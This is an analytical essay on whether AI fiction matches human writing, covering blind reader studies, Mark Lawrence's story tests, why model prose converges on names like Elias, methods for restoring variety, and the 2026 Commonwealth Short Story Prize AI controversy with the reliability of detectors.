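Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference between the preferences of experts and general readers after fine-tuning. The main study, which had far more general readers and analysed individual choices, found that general readers still favoured AI by a wider margin than experts did. The larger sample is the better guide, so fine-tuning probably shrank the gap a lot without closing it.

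The experts also agreed with one another more than general readers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, experts scored between 0.41 and 0.67 on writing quality, and general readers between 0.07 and 0.22. General readers did prefer AI on average, but they agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict, so the average is a poor guide to what any one of them will like.

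### Why the experts changed their minds

Although authorship was hidden, readers may have recognised some of the AI excerpts produced by prompting. AI detectors flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In the prompted comparison, readers tended to reject the excerpts that a detector scored as more machine-like. Clichés accounted for about 16% of this link, and for about 1% after fine-tuning. A writing teacher who has marked many AI-written essays could spot the habits of prompted prose without a label.

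So the experts may have rejected prompted prose because it was bad, because they recognised it as AI, or both. Their written explanations suggest that quality mattered a good deal. One prompted excerpt imitated a Junot Díaz story in which a man's fiancée finds out he has cheated on her with fifty women. The original is fast, profane and funny. Gemini's version described the man's remorse as "a suffocating blanket" and told the reader that some broken things can never be fixed. All three experts preferred the human imitation for style, and their objections to specific phrases in Gemini's would be sound whoever had written it.

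After fine-tuning, the model's version of the same scene used Spanish slang and jokes, and all three experts judged it closer to Díaz than the human version. The result was similar for Tony Tulathimutte, although the model had only his two published books to train on. In his scene, a man emails everyone he knows to say that he is gay and gets mild, friendly replies. The fine-tuned model called the replies "a turbocharged Like button", and the experts praised its distinctive narrative voice. Across all the authors, training on more books did not lead to larger gains.

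An earlier analysis, *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), fits the prompting results. It compared the measurable features of four sets of stories and examined which stories each reader preferred. Literary critics chose the AI text only 13% of the time in the contest between GPT-4 and Patricio Pron, and expert evaluators in another dataset chose AI text 2% of the time. These low rates may reflect how ordinary chatbots wrote, which fine-tuning can change, rather than a limit on what language models could write.

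Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost between $25 and $276 per author, while the human writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The comparison leaves out the planning, joining of parts and editing needed to produce a novel, which could easily cost more than generating the text.

### What the writers said afterwards

A few weeks after the judging, 21 of the 28 writers gave hour-long interviews. Before the interview, each received 15 pairs of excerpts. In ten of the pairs, a judge had preferred an AI excerpt to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had chosen an AI excerpt over another participant's.

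Many of the writers were shaken. One described feeling "pretty horrified", and another began searching their own work for "the thing that is mine alone". Several lost their confidence that they could recognise AI writing. Some decided that the value of writing lay in thinking something through, which blind comparisons don't measure. One thought that AI's tendency to make prose sound alike was no different from that of American MFA programmes.

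The interviews are good evidence of how writers feel when they lose to AI, but weaker evidence of how often they lose. The researchers showed the writers only pairs that AI had won, from both the prompting and the fine-tuning stages. Even a writer who had beaten the prompted models most of the time would have seen only losses.

Some of the judging and human writing behind the quality results may not have been the participants' best work. One writer admitted to looking mainly for readability when judging, and said they might have chosen "the easier as opposed to the more unique" excerpt. Another said of the writing task that "on some level I'm viewing it as labor".

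### The New York Times quiz

The Chakrabarty study compared AI with trained imitators of famous authors. A quiz that Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson published in the New York Times on 9 March 2026 compared Claude Opus 4.5 with famous authors themselves. Readers chose the passage they preferred from each of five short pairs. According to SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors*, more than 86,000 people took part and 54% preferred the AI writing.

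Tures reports in *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?* that the journalists had the model start from an existing piece of strong writing and "craft its own version using its own voice". The essay *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* reprints all ten passages and gives the split for each pair.

| Human passage | What the AI version was about | Chose human | Chose AI |
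|---|---|---|---|
| Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian*: war will always exist | A church that nobody will repair | 50% | 50% |
| Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea*: the dangers of magic | The hidden costs of magical healing | 51% | 49% |
| Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World*: science as a source of spirituality | Our bodies are made of matter from stars | 35% | 65% |
| Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall*: the power of concealment | Letters with several meanings | 56% | 44% |
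| Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish": a caught fish that doesn't fight | The burial of an owl | 52% | 48% |

The AI shares average 51%, not 54%. The higher figure may be the share of people who chose AI in most pairs, rather than AI's share of all choices. Either way, AI's overall lead depends on the Sagan pair. In the other four pairs, all fiction or poetry, AI averaged 48%. The quiz is therefore poor evidence that readers prefer AI fiction to great fiction, though it does suggest that a large audience is almost evenly divided between them when it sees only a few sentences.

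Having 86,000 readers makes each percentage precise, at least for the kind of person who takes such quizzes. But there were so few passages that a different extract from Sagan, or a second attempt by Claude, could have changed the overall result by several points. The format also had biases in both directions. Some readers must have recognised Bishop's fish or McCarthy's judge, which probably helped the human side. Claude had the advantage of writing passages that only had to work alone, while the human authors had written theirs to work within a book or a poem.

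Seeing the originals helped Claude less than it might seem, because it kept little of their content. Its dead owl shares little with Bishop's fish except that both are closely described animals. But Claude did have an example of the length, tone and seriousness to aim for, whereas Mantel had to find the subject of *Wolf Hall* as well as the words.

Some close readers thought the split showed carelessness. The essay's author preferred the human passage in all five pairs and argues that Claude's comparisons don't make sense when read closely. Le Guin writes that "to light a candle is to cast a shadow", which is physically true and also fits her point about magic. Claude writes that a fever brought down "will rise again somewhere", but gives the reader no reason to believe that healing does harm elsewhere. A commenter on the essay defended Claude's imitation of Mantel as "really good" and thought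 it had the layers of meaning it describes.

### Mark Lawrence's flash fiction tests

The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence has twice run a public test with complete stories instead of extracts. In the first test, Lawrence (2023) posted stories of about 350 words about meeting a dragon, some by published authors and some by ChatGPT running GPT-4. The human stories did better overall, although two of the three highest-rated stories were by AI.

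In August 2025 Lawrence repeated the test with GPT-5 and better-known writers. The human stories came from Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts, Christian Cameron and Lawrence himself, who have sold about 15 million books between them. All eight stories answered the prompt "a demon", and GPT-5 also received brief suggestions about tone or setting so that its four stories would differ (Lawrence 2025, *So ... is AI writing any good?*).

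Lawrence (2025), in *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)*, reports that this time the AI stories had a higher average rating than the human ones, and one of them came first. Readers also voted on who had written each story. The majority was right about three stories and wrong about three, and the vote was too close to call on two. One of the competing authors who took the test got four out of five guesses wrong and named two AI stories as the best.

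Lawrence warns that the test was not rigorous. About 3,000 people voted on the origin of the first story but only 1,129 rated the last one, so different groups rated different stories. There were also only eight stories, and if human and AI stories were equally good on average, an AI story would still come first half the time. *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* adds that AI took three of the top four places, but AI would take at least three of them by chance about one time in four.

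The guesses about authorship are more informative, because some of the majorities were large. Most voters correctly identified Lawrence's story as human, and most mistook Wurts's for AI. They noticed real differences between the stories but didn't know which ones distinguished human writing from AI. The same thing may have happened with poetry. Read's *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* cites a 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery in which people trying to identify AI poems were right only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Readers who assume that polished writing is human and awkward writing is AI will often be wrong.

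*AIs can beat human fiction writers*, a critical review of the eight stories, argues that nobody who liked the winning story can have read it attentively. That story begins with a demon at a bus stop, licking condensation off the glass "as if tasting the air for secrets". The demon wears a suit the colour of overripe plums and has eyes like brake lights, but the review finds that together these details mean nothing. In another AI story, a priest fights a demon and leaves the message "Don't pray. Fight." The message sounds as if the priest has changed over the course of the story, but the priest was willing to fight from the start.

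But the review criticises the human stories almost as harshly. It describes only Lawrence's story as competently written, and it quotes an awkward sentence from another in which a boy "smirked with a swagger". It concludes that the AI stories won mainly because the novelists' flash fiction was so weak. Flash fiction is a specialised form, and these authors mostly write long series. One author declined Lawrence's invitation for this reason.

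### Could AI keep it up for a whole book?

Critics of these tests often say that a paragraph is the wrong thing to judge. Mauk, in *a simple question about ai and art*, points out that people buy whole books by Han Kang or Cormac McCarthy, not single paragraphs. The relevant comparison is therefore between a book by McCarthy and one by an AI imitating him.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon reply that an excerpt isolates voice and style, which a writer has to sustain throughout any longer work. This is a fair defence, since a model that couldn't write a good page would have little chance of writing a good novel. But a 100,000-word novel contains more than 220 passages of 450 words, and the later ones have to make use of the earlier ones. The researchers deliberately trained their models on passages that made sense alone, so the models learned very little from this training about how one scene prepares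 for another.

Lawrence's second test shows that AI can please readers with a complete story, at least a very short one. But if the critical review is right, two of the AI stories had structural problems even at 350 words, because their endings didn't follow from what came before. Most voters didn't seem to mind. Lawrence predicted that humans would win every comparison if the stories were 20,000 words long. He was talking about the models of 2025, and whole books are the best way to test his prediction.

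### Does imitation count?

In the Chakrabarty study, both sides received the style and the events of the scene from a published author, so the comparison left out much of what people admire in great fiction. Moshfegh had to invent a narrator who finds comfort in footage of a falling woman and make that narrator believable, while the competitors only had to write the scene.

The fine-tuned models learned Moshfegh's style from her own writing. Their success shows that a model can reproduce a distinctive style once someone has invented it and published enough examples. It is very weak evidence that a model could have invented the style, just as painting a convincing Cézanne does not make someone Cézanne's equal.

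Imitation can't fully explain the quality result, though. Readers judging quality did not see the original passage and were asked only which excerpt was better written. The experts still chose the fine-tuned models' excerpts slightly more often than those by trained writers. Writing a given scene well takes many decisions about rhythm, detail and what to leave out, and on this evidence the models' choices were at least as good as the trained writers'.

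But the humans were at a disadvantage. Most novelists do their best work in their own voice, and this experiment had the writers imitate someone else's. They worked from 20 sample passages and their memory of the author, while each model trained on the author's complete works. On average, the models received 583 times as much text through fine-tuning as through prompting. Letting each writer use their own style would be fairer to the humans, but then nobody could score how closely the writing matched a given author.

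### Were the human competitors the best?

The 28 writers were very good, and several have since won Stegner Fellowships, among the most competitive in American fiction, or signed with major publishers. But they were mostly between 25 and 35 and near the start of their careers, and each was writing a short exercise for $75. Beating them is impressive for a model, but it doesn't show that the model can write as well as Ishiguro or Munro.

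The researchers left the original authors out of the contest because readers might have recognised their passages or found them online. As a result, no expert in the study chose between a passage by a fine-tuned model and one by the author it was imitating. The Times quiz used great authors, but it had a general audience and no fine-tuned models. Lawrence's authors were famous, but they were working in an unfamiliar form. Pron, an eminent writer, easily beat GPT-4 in a contest with expert judges, but the model had not been fine-tuned.

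These results could mean that a model equals the best writers over a single page, or that it beats talented beginners but still falls well short of the best. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could ask eminent authors for unpublished passages, which readers could not recognise, and have experts compare them with the work of models fine-tuned on those authors.

The models tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all date from 2024, so the experts' strong preference for human writing when the models were only prompted may not hold for the models of late 2026. Newer models might also gain more from fine-tuning, in which case the study would understate what AI can do on a single page.

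### Do general readers just reward clarity?

General readers often explained their choices by saying that a passage flowed well or was easier to follow. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long", although Wallace is well known for long sentences. The experts wrote more about the narrator's perspective, the imagery and the way particular details revealed a character. The question may have encouraged the emphasis on clarity, since both groups were told to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness.

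If readers mainly want easy prose, they will prefer a smooth, conventional writer to a difficult one, and many great authors are difficult. The closing text of the Times quiz unintentionally illustrated this attitude by describing McCarthy's line "As well ask men what they think of stone" as clunky. Persico-Shammas (2026) replied in *LLM Creative Writing* that the phrasing is deliberate, because this is how McCarthy's judge speaks. A reader who takes such a line for a mistake will prefer a version without it.

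But clarity doesn't explain the fine-tuning results well. Fine-tuning made the prose more like that of 30 distinctive authors, and some of it became harder to read. If general readers cared only about ease of reading, their preference for AI should have fallen, but it rose from about 57% to 70%. Some individual readers did favor clearer prose, as the objection predicts. One general reader found the AI imitation of Tulathimutte hard to follow and chose the simpler human version, which all three experts had rejected.

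Inattention is harder to rule out. The researchers excluded participants who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but the two excerpts can total 900 words, which most adults need more than three minutes to read. Someone could have skimmed both and stayed in the study, although having to justify each choice in writing would have discouraged this. The experts wrote longer explanations that quoted the text more often, and they agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. Their modest preference for the fine-tuned models is therefore stronger evidence that AI can match the best writing than the general readers' large preference is.

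## Why model writing comes out alike

Readers in a blind comparison see only one or two texts at a time, so the results can't show whether a writer keeps producing the same thing. A text is original to the extent that it departs from earlier work, but a model can write original texts that lack variety because they differ little from one another. If a model writes a fine story about a lighthouse keeper named Elias who signals to the stars, someone who reads only that story may admire it as original, but an editor who receives fifty versions of it from fifty different people will not.

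Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write a story 5,000 times each, with no further instructions. Half of the 20,000 stories mentioned a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias. At least one of 11 words, including "Mara", "Elara", "keeper" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Anthropic's model titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

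Such a bare request is close to a worst case for variety, though the researchers saw similar behaviour with more complex prompts. The models also had no memory of what they had already written, so they started each story as if it were the first. A novelist asked for a thousand stories would soon stop writing about lighthouses. Part of the sameness therefore comes from comparing a thousand first attempts by one writer with the work of many writers. The sameness still matters to readers, because many people make their first request to the same few models.

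### Habits of style

A familiar habit in model writing is to deny one thing before asserting another, as in "It's not X, it's Y". *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) found this construction 6.3 times as often in some models' output as in human writing. According to Pangram, which sells an AI detector, such sentences helped raise suspicions about a story that won a regional prize in 2026. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) investigates the spread of the related phrase "rather than" in academic prose.

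In the New York Times quiz in *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, three of Claude's five passages say what something is not and then what it is, although the originals were by very different writers. Claude's version of Mantel has "Ambiguity was not weakness. It was survival." Its version of Sagan has "not to feel small. It is to feel implicated in something vast", and its version of Le Guin has "Not from cruelty, but from understanding". Each works well enough alone, so a single example is hard to object to. Among the human passages, only Sagan's has anything like this construction.

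Groups of three, which readers also complain about, are a weaker sign of AI. Claude used one in the quiz when it blamed a ruined roof on "weather and time and indifference", but four of the five human passages also contain one, including Mantel's "fears, fantasies, desires" and Bishop's "battered and venerable and homely".

In 2,000 pieces of creative writing by Google's Gemma 3 12B, Paech and colleagues found the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as in human text, and phrases about a heart hammering against ribs nearly 1,200 times as often. The ratios are so large partly because the human rate is almost zero. A common construction such as "not X but Y" may bother readers more at six times the human rate than a rare name does at thousands of times.

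Models also tend to explain feelings and themes that a reader could infer. *StoryScope*, as quoted by 404 Media, found that the narrator explicitly explains the theme in 77% of AI stories and 52% of human ones. A story about grief, for instance, typically ends with the narrator stating the lesson. Because more than half of the human stories also explain their theme, the habit alone is weak evidence of whether a person or a model wrote a given story.

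### How training narrows the choice

Researchers call the loss of variety "mode collapse" because a model's answers concentrate on the most probable ones, or modes. It can happen even when every rater judges honestly and the training works as intended.

Reward-based training makes a text's probability proportional to p × exp(r/β), where p is its starting probability, r its reward and β the strength of the penalty for drifting. If "door", "study" and "piano" are equally good ways to continue the story about Ruth, they should earn equal rewards. The factor exp(r/β) is then the same for all three and cancels out when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, so starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would not change. Ideal training of this kind would therefore preserve the variety among equally good answers.

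Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters spoil this by favouring familiar text. They measure familiarity by log p, the logarithm of the probability the starting model gives the text. If u is the text's real quality and α is the weight raters put on familiarity, then:

r = u + α log p

Substituting this into the formula gives p × exp(u/β) × exp((α log p)/β). The last factor equals p^(α/β), so the new probability is proportional to:

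p^(1 + α/β) × exp(u/β)

Among equally good texts, exp(u/β) again cancels, but p now has an exponent above 1. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3. The cubes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which sum to 0.16. Dividing each cube by that sum gives about 0.78 for "door", 0.17 for "study" and 0.05 for "piano". The probability of the piano story has fallen from 0.2 to 0.05, even though people thought it was as good as the others.

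An exponent of 3 has the same effect as a temperature of one third. Raising the temperature to 3 would undo that effect here, but it would also make wrong words more likely elsewhere.

*Verbalized Sampling* tested for this bias using 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had scored as equally correct. On average, the raters found the more familiar answer more helpful, and α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model measured familiarity. This is good evidence that the bias exists, at least for helpfulness ratings. But the estimates measure familiarity per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole text. For a 100-token answer, 0.57 per token corresponds to an α of only 0.0057. With β at 0.1, the exponent would be about 1.06, too close to 1 to change much. The derivation shows how a preference for familiar text could reduce variety, but the measurement doesn't establish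 that it causes most of the loss.

Training can also preserve an imbalance in the starting model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) considers a model that initially favours one answer over another by 99% to 1%. If half the raters prefer each answer, the two answers earn equal rewards, and the trained model still gives the first answer 99% of the time.

### Why Elias?

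Elias is not an especially common name, though a taste for familiar text would seem to favour common ones. Hamilton and Mimno found it 2.7 times per million words in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. In the models' stories it appeared 2,428 times per million, about 900 times as often.

The researchers looked for the source of the models' favoured words in the published training data of Olmo 3. "Elias" was nearly as rare in the fiction used for pretraining as in the novels. It was more frequent in the stories used for post-training, at 52.7 per million, but still far less frequent than in the models' output. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contained any of the 11 favoured words. The share of stories containing at least one rose from 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the final stage of reward-based training.

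The exponent can turn a small preference into a large one. If a model picks Elias 10% of the time and each of ninety other names 1% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, an exponent of 3 would raise Elias to about 92%. The exponent doesn't explain why the model preferred Elias in the first place. Hamilton and Mimno found that much of the post-training fiction was fan fiction or had adult content. They suggest that models may learn to avoid copyrighted characters and unsafe material, which would leave harmless tales of lighthouse keepers and clockmakers. They present this as speculation, and no one has tested it directly.

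### How similar are the answers?

The best-known measurements come from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. Software converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning, then scored the similarity of each pair, with 1 as the maximum. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models to the same request had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same motto, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

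For comparison, answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this baseline is too low. Two metaphors about time, one comparing it to a river and the other to a thief, will be more like each other than like a description of a phone case. The team measured pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20% to 32% of pairs above 0.8. In the original study, about 61% of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The effect is still real, but smaller than it first appeared.

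Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the request for a metaphor about time with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and in 85.1% of those that offered only one metaphor. But time drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Whether the models are unusually repetitive depends on how often people would choose the river. The researchers tried to find out with a small online survey, but suspected that most of the answers came from language models and discarded the results.

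*StoryScope* compared 10,272 published human stories with five AI versions of each, averaging almost 5,000 words. It scored every story by how unusual its combination of narrative choices was, on a scale where 1 is the rarest. Human stories averaged 0.71 and AI stories 0.49. That gap may partly be because AI wrote five sixths of the stories, which makes any human habit look unusual. But the five models, each from a different company, also resembled one another more than they resembled the human authors.

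A study with more elaborate prompts found more variety. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (Wilkens 2026), models wrote chapters of novels on behalf of invented authors with their own biographies. The AI chapters were less alike than the prestigious human novels in the comparison, and their vocabulary distinguished them only weakly from human fiction. Some of this variety came from the prompts, since different biographies give a model different starting points. A writer who supplies a detailed premise may therefore see much less sameness than someone who types "write a story". But *StoryScope*'s prompts also specified a premise, and its models still made similar choices about how to tell the story.

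### Asking for several answers

The easiest remedy is to change the request. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee together with the probability of each. This should produce more variety, because the model would give a typical range of jokes instead of the single most typical one.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) offers some independent support for the idea that a model can state a distribution better than it can follow one. In one of its examples, a model produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the distribution it was supposed to match.

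*Verbalized Sampling* reports these average diversity scores, where higher means more varied:

| Task | One answer per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from asking for a list, and the probabilities add a smaller amount. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found, on different tasks, that the method did no better than asking for all the answers at once. For stories, however, human raters scored variety, on a scale from 1 to 4, at 2.74 with single requests, 2.76 with lists and 3.06 with probabilities. The main drawback is some loss of quality, which was worse in smaller models. Someone with taste also has to choose among the five answers.

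Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording the request instead, for example by telling the model it is a poet known for startling imagery. All five rewordings made the answers more varied by most of their measures, and the strongest reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 34% of the answers they could classify. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) cites a similar result for fiction, in which expert prompting changed the conventions a story used but did not reliably make plots seem more diverse.

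Several models working together can also help, if they don't copy one another. In *LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), three model writers with different personas commented on each other's first drafts, then revised their own without seeing the others' revisions. The test used a small Llama model and 300-word science fiction stories. The group's stories differed more from a collection of classic novels than a single model writer's did, and another model scored them higher. An odd or confused story could also differ from the classics, so treating that difference as an improvement depends on the scoring model's judgement.

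### Banning the clichés

Models told to avoid favourite names such as Elias and Elara repeat other names instead. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested this with 20 models and 44,782 stories in four languages. When they gave models lists of banned names, the share of characters with real, attested names also fell by more than half.

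Their own method keeps track of the names the system has already used. The model writes a story with placeholders for the names, then suggests several sets of names with a probability for each. Software multiplies each probability by exp(−λs), where s reflects how often those names have already appeared and λ sets the strength of the penalty. It then draws a set using the resulting weights and records the names for next time. This is much like the training formula in reverse, since being common now makes a name less likely to be chosen.

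With ordinary prompting, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time, as often as if the model had chosen evenly from about 14 names. The new method reduced this to 0.4%, equivalent to 250 names, and the names remained about as natural as before. The method requires extra calls to the model and only varies names, so the stories may still repeat other details, such as a lighthouse setting.

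Paech and colleagues' software can remove phrases as well. When the model writes a banned phrase, the software goes back to where the phrase began, lowers the probability of its first word and lets the model continue from there. It removed "not X but Y" completely in one test and could handle 8,000 banned patterns, but it slowed writing by 69% to 96%. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 to avoid the same patterns removed 83% to 92% of them, with almost no change in quality as scored by another model. Readers would probably welcome either improvement, but neither gives the model anything new to write about.

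### Rewarding variety in training

Developers can also try to remove the cause during post-training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method that trains the model on answers that are both good and rare, and another that rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model to produce varied answers on demand, and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses special markers that each prompt a different kind of answer.

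Suppose training adds a bonus for rarity, −δ log p, to the reward. The exponent in the formula becomes 1 + (α − δ)/β. If δ equals α, the bonus cancels the raters' taste for the familiar, and the probability of "piano" returns to 0.2. A larger δ makes the model more likely to produce unusual text than it was before this training. At δ = α + β the exponent is 0, and two texts with the same quality score are equally likely, however strange one of them is. Nonsense is rare too, so the reward must measure quality well enough to penalize it.

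These methods require access to a model's weights and more training for each new version, so ordinary users can't apply them to a commercial chatbot. Developers can, but they have limited reason to, because each customer usually sees one answer at a time and may be happiest with the typical one, while the sameness harms everyone who reads the results.

### A limit of the method or a choice?

Much of the sameness comes from how companies currently train their models. Models' writing is more varied before post-training, and *Verbalized Sampling* recovered about two thirds of that variety through prompting alone, so much of it must remain in the weights. A commenter on *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* called it tragic to put "the entire human style-space into a network" and then tear most of it out. An experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues supports the commenter, since fine-tuning on one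 author's books was enough to make a model drop its usual style.

It is less clear that better training choices would produce more varied ideas. A model that stops writing "not X but Y" and never repeats a name may still explain its themes and choose the expected plot. The rewordings that made metaphors more varied had no clear effect on the number of ideas, and editing the AI stories for style barely reduced how well *StoryScope* could detect them. Restoring the starting model's probabilities brings back only the ideas that model already had. These results are far from showing a permanent limit, because nobody has yet trained a leading model mainly to tell stories that differ in structure.

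The resemblance between different companies' models is a more serious problem for AI fiction than one model's repetition. Great writers repeat themselves too. Haruki Murakami returns to cats, wells and jazz in book after book, and readers don't mind because few other novelists write that way. A model that wrote only about lighthouses could also be a distinguished author if no one else wrote about them. Most remedies make a model's answers more varied without necessarily giving it a distinctive style.

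## Prizes and whole books as a test of AI fiction

A prize jury reads so many entries that it would soon tire of the characters AI models tend to repeat, such as lighthouse keepers called Elias, so winning a prize could be stronger evidence of quality than winning a blind comparison of excerpts. In 2026 several juries honoured fiction that other people later claimed was AI-written, and some commentators treated the wins as a milestone for AI. But the writers in the best-known cases deny using AI, and the organisers of two prizes investigated their winners and cleared them. The wins can't be used as evidence about AI without first establishing whether AI wrote the work.

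### What a clean test would need

A prize win shows most about a model's ability when the judges neither know nor suspect that a model was involved, since that belief could bias them for or against the text. It also has to be clear how much the model contributed, because a person who invented the plot, chose the best of forty drafts and rewrote the ending deserves much of the credit. The human competitors have to be strong too, because beating weak entries shows little about the model.

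A clean test also needs a count of the AI entries that lost. The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize received 7,806 stories and had five regional winners. Suppose models had entirely written 400 of those stories, and these were exactly as good as the rest. We would expect about 0.26 AI stories among the five winners, so three would be remarkable. If models had written 4,000, we would expect about 2.6, and three AI winners would suggest only that models were about average.

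A Chinese science fiction contest came close to meeting two of these conditions in 2023. *Award-Winning AI Literature*, a list of prizes for works that used AI or that people suspected of using it, describes how Shen Yang entered a story, "The Land of Machine Memories". AI generated the title, the prose and the pen name over 66 rounds of prompting. The organiser had invited the entry and hid the experiment from the judges, who gave the story a second prize. However, 18 stories shared the second prize, and 90 of the roughly 200 entries won an award.

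### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The Commonwealth prize is much more selective, and its judges read the stories without the authors' names. The Caribbean winner in May 2026 was "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, about a poor farmer who plots to kill his wife. One judge praised its language as "precise yet richly evocative", according to the Commonwealth Foundation's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026).

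Within days of the announcement, readers on social media pointed to the story's many sentences of the form "not X, not Y, but Z". Someone ran it through Pangram's detector, which classified all of it as AI-written. *AI is writing prize winning fiction* (2026) reports that Pangram then tested the prize's archive of regional winners back to 2012 and flagged three of the five from 2026 and one of the five from 2025. The detector splits a text into segments and reports the share it classifies as AI-written. The 2025 story's score of 88% therefore means that the detector classified most of its segments as AI-written, not that there is an 88% probability that the author used AI.

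The literary magazine Granta published the winning stories online but had no part in choosing them. Its publisher, Sigrid Rausing, said the magazine had shown Nazir's story to Claude, whose response described it as "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". The response also included a few passages that seemed too oddly specific for a model to have produced unprompted. This adds little to the evidence, because Claude is a general chatbot rather than a detector with a known error rate. Rausing acknowledged that the criticism might reflect AI bias and wrote that "perhaps we never will know" the truth about the story.

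Nazir says the story is his own work. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) quotes his argument that detectors give false positives on "highly polished human prose". He told the Observer that chronic health conditions prevent him from typing at a desk for long, so he dictates to speech-to-text software and does little editing by keyboard. John Edward DeMicoli, the winner for Canada and Europe, objected in WhosWho.mt's *Documentary evidence carries far greater weight* that detectors had analysed the published version of his story, which had been edited after the judges read the manuscript.

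The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, at first relied on the writers' assurances. Its director-general, Razmi Farook, explained in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) that putting unpublished stories into an AI checker would raise problems of consent and ownership. The foundation then spent a month reviewing the stories. It interviewed all the regional winners, consulted the judges and examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, again without AI tools. On 22 June, Farook announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) that the foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". Nazir became the overall winner eight days later.

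The foundation saw evidence that the accusers had not seen, which is a good reason to take its finding seriously. But it was also judging its own prize, and its statement lists the types of evidence it examined without describing what any one writer's drafts contained, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Scroll.in reported that Granta has stopped publishing the prize's winners. The foundation has delayed the opening of the 2027 competition until January to revise its rules, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Commonwealth Foundation delays entry for 2027 Short Story Prize* (2026).

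If Nazir wrote the story without AI, its success is no evidence of what models can do. If a model wrote most of it, AI prose got past at least seven readers and beat thousands of human entries. Even then, the win might reflect the jury's judgment more than the model's ability. The Jamaican novelist Marlon James, a Booker Prize winner, was amazed that an international competition could reward the line "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink". The Trinidadian novelist Kevin Jared Hosein, who won the same regional prize in 2015, thought the story's metaphors added nothing to its characters.

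Lina Abushouk, whom Global Voices also quotes, argues that the literary world has reduced "authentic" postcolonial fiction to a formula of dense atmosphere, hard labour and endurance. A model could reproduce that formula convincingly because so many published stories follow it. On this view, a model might win a prize by giving the judges what they expect, without writing anything the best authors would admire. The argument doesn't depend on who wrote Nazir's story, since a human writer could follow the formula too.

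### How reliable AI detectors are

Most AI detectors are classifiers, programs trained on human and AI texts to tell the two apart. A detector can wrongly flag human writing (a false positive) or miss AI writing (a false negative).

Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, objects that AI detectors are unreliable and biased against people who write non-standard English, and links to Stanford University's account of a study by Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023). Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors at the time treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often choose common words.

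Newer detectors can be much more accurate. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested four on nearly 2,000 human passages, including extracts from novels, and on AI versions of them. Only Pangram could detect AI text reliably while keeping false positives to 0.5% or less. A prize that rejects all detector evidence because of the 2023 result is relying on outdated information.

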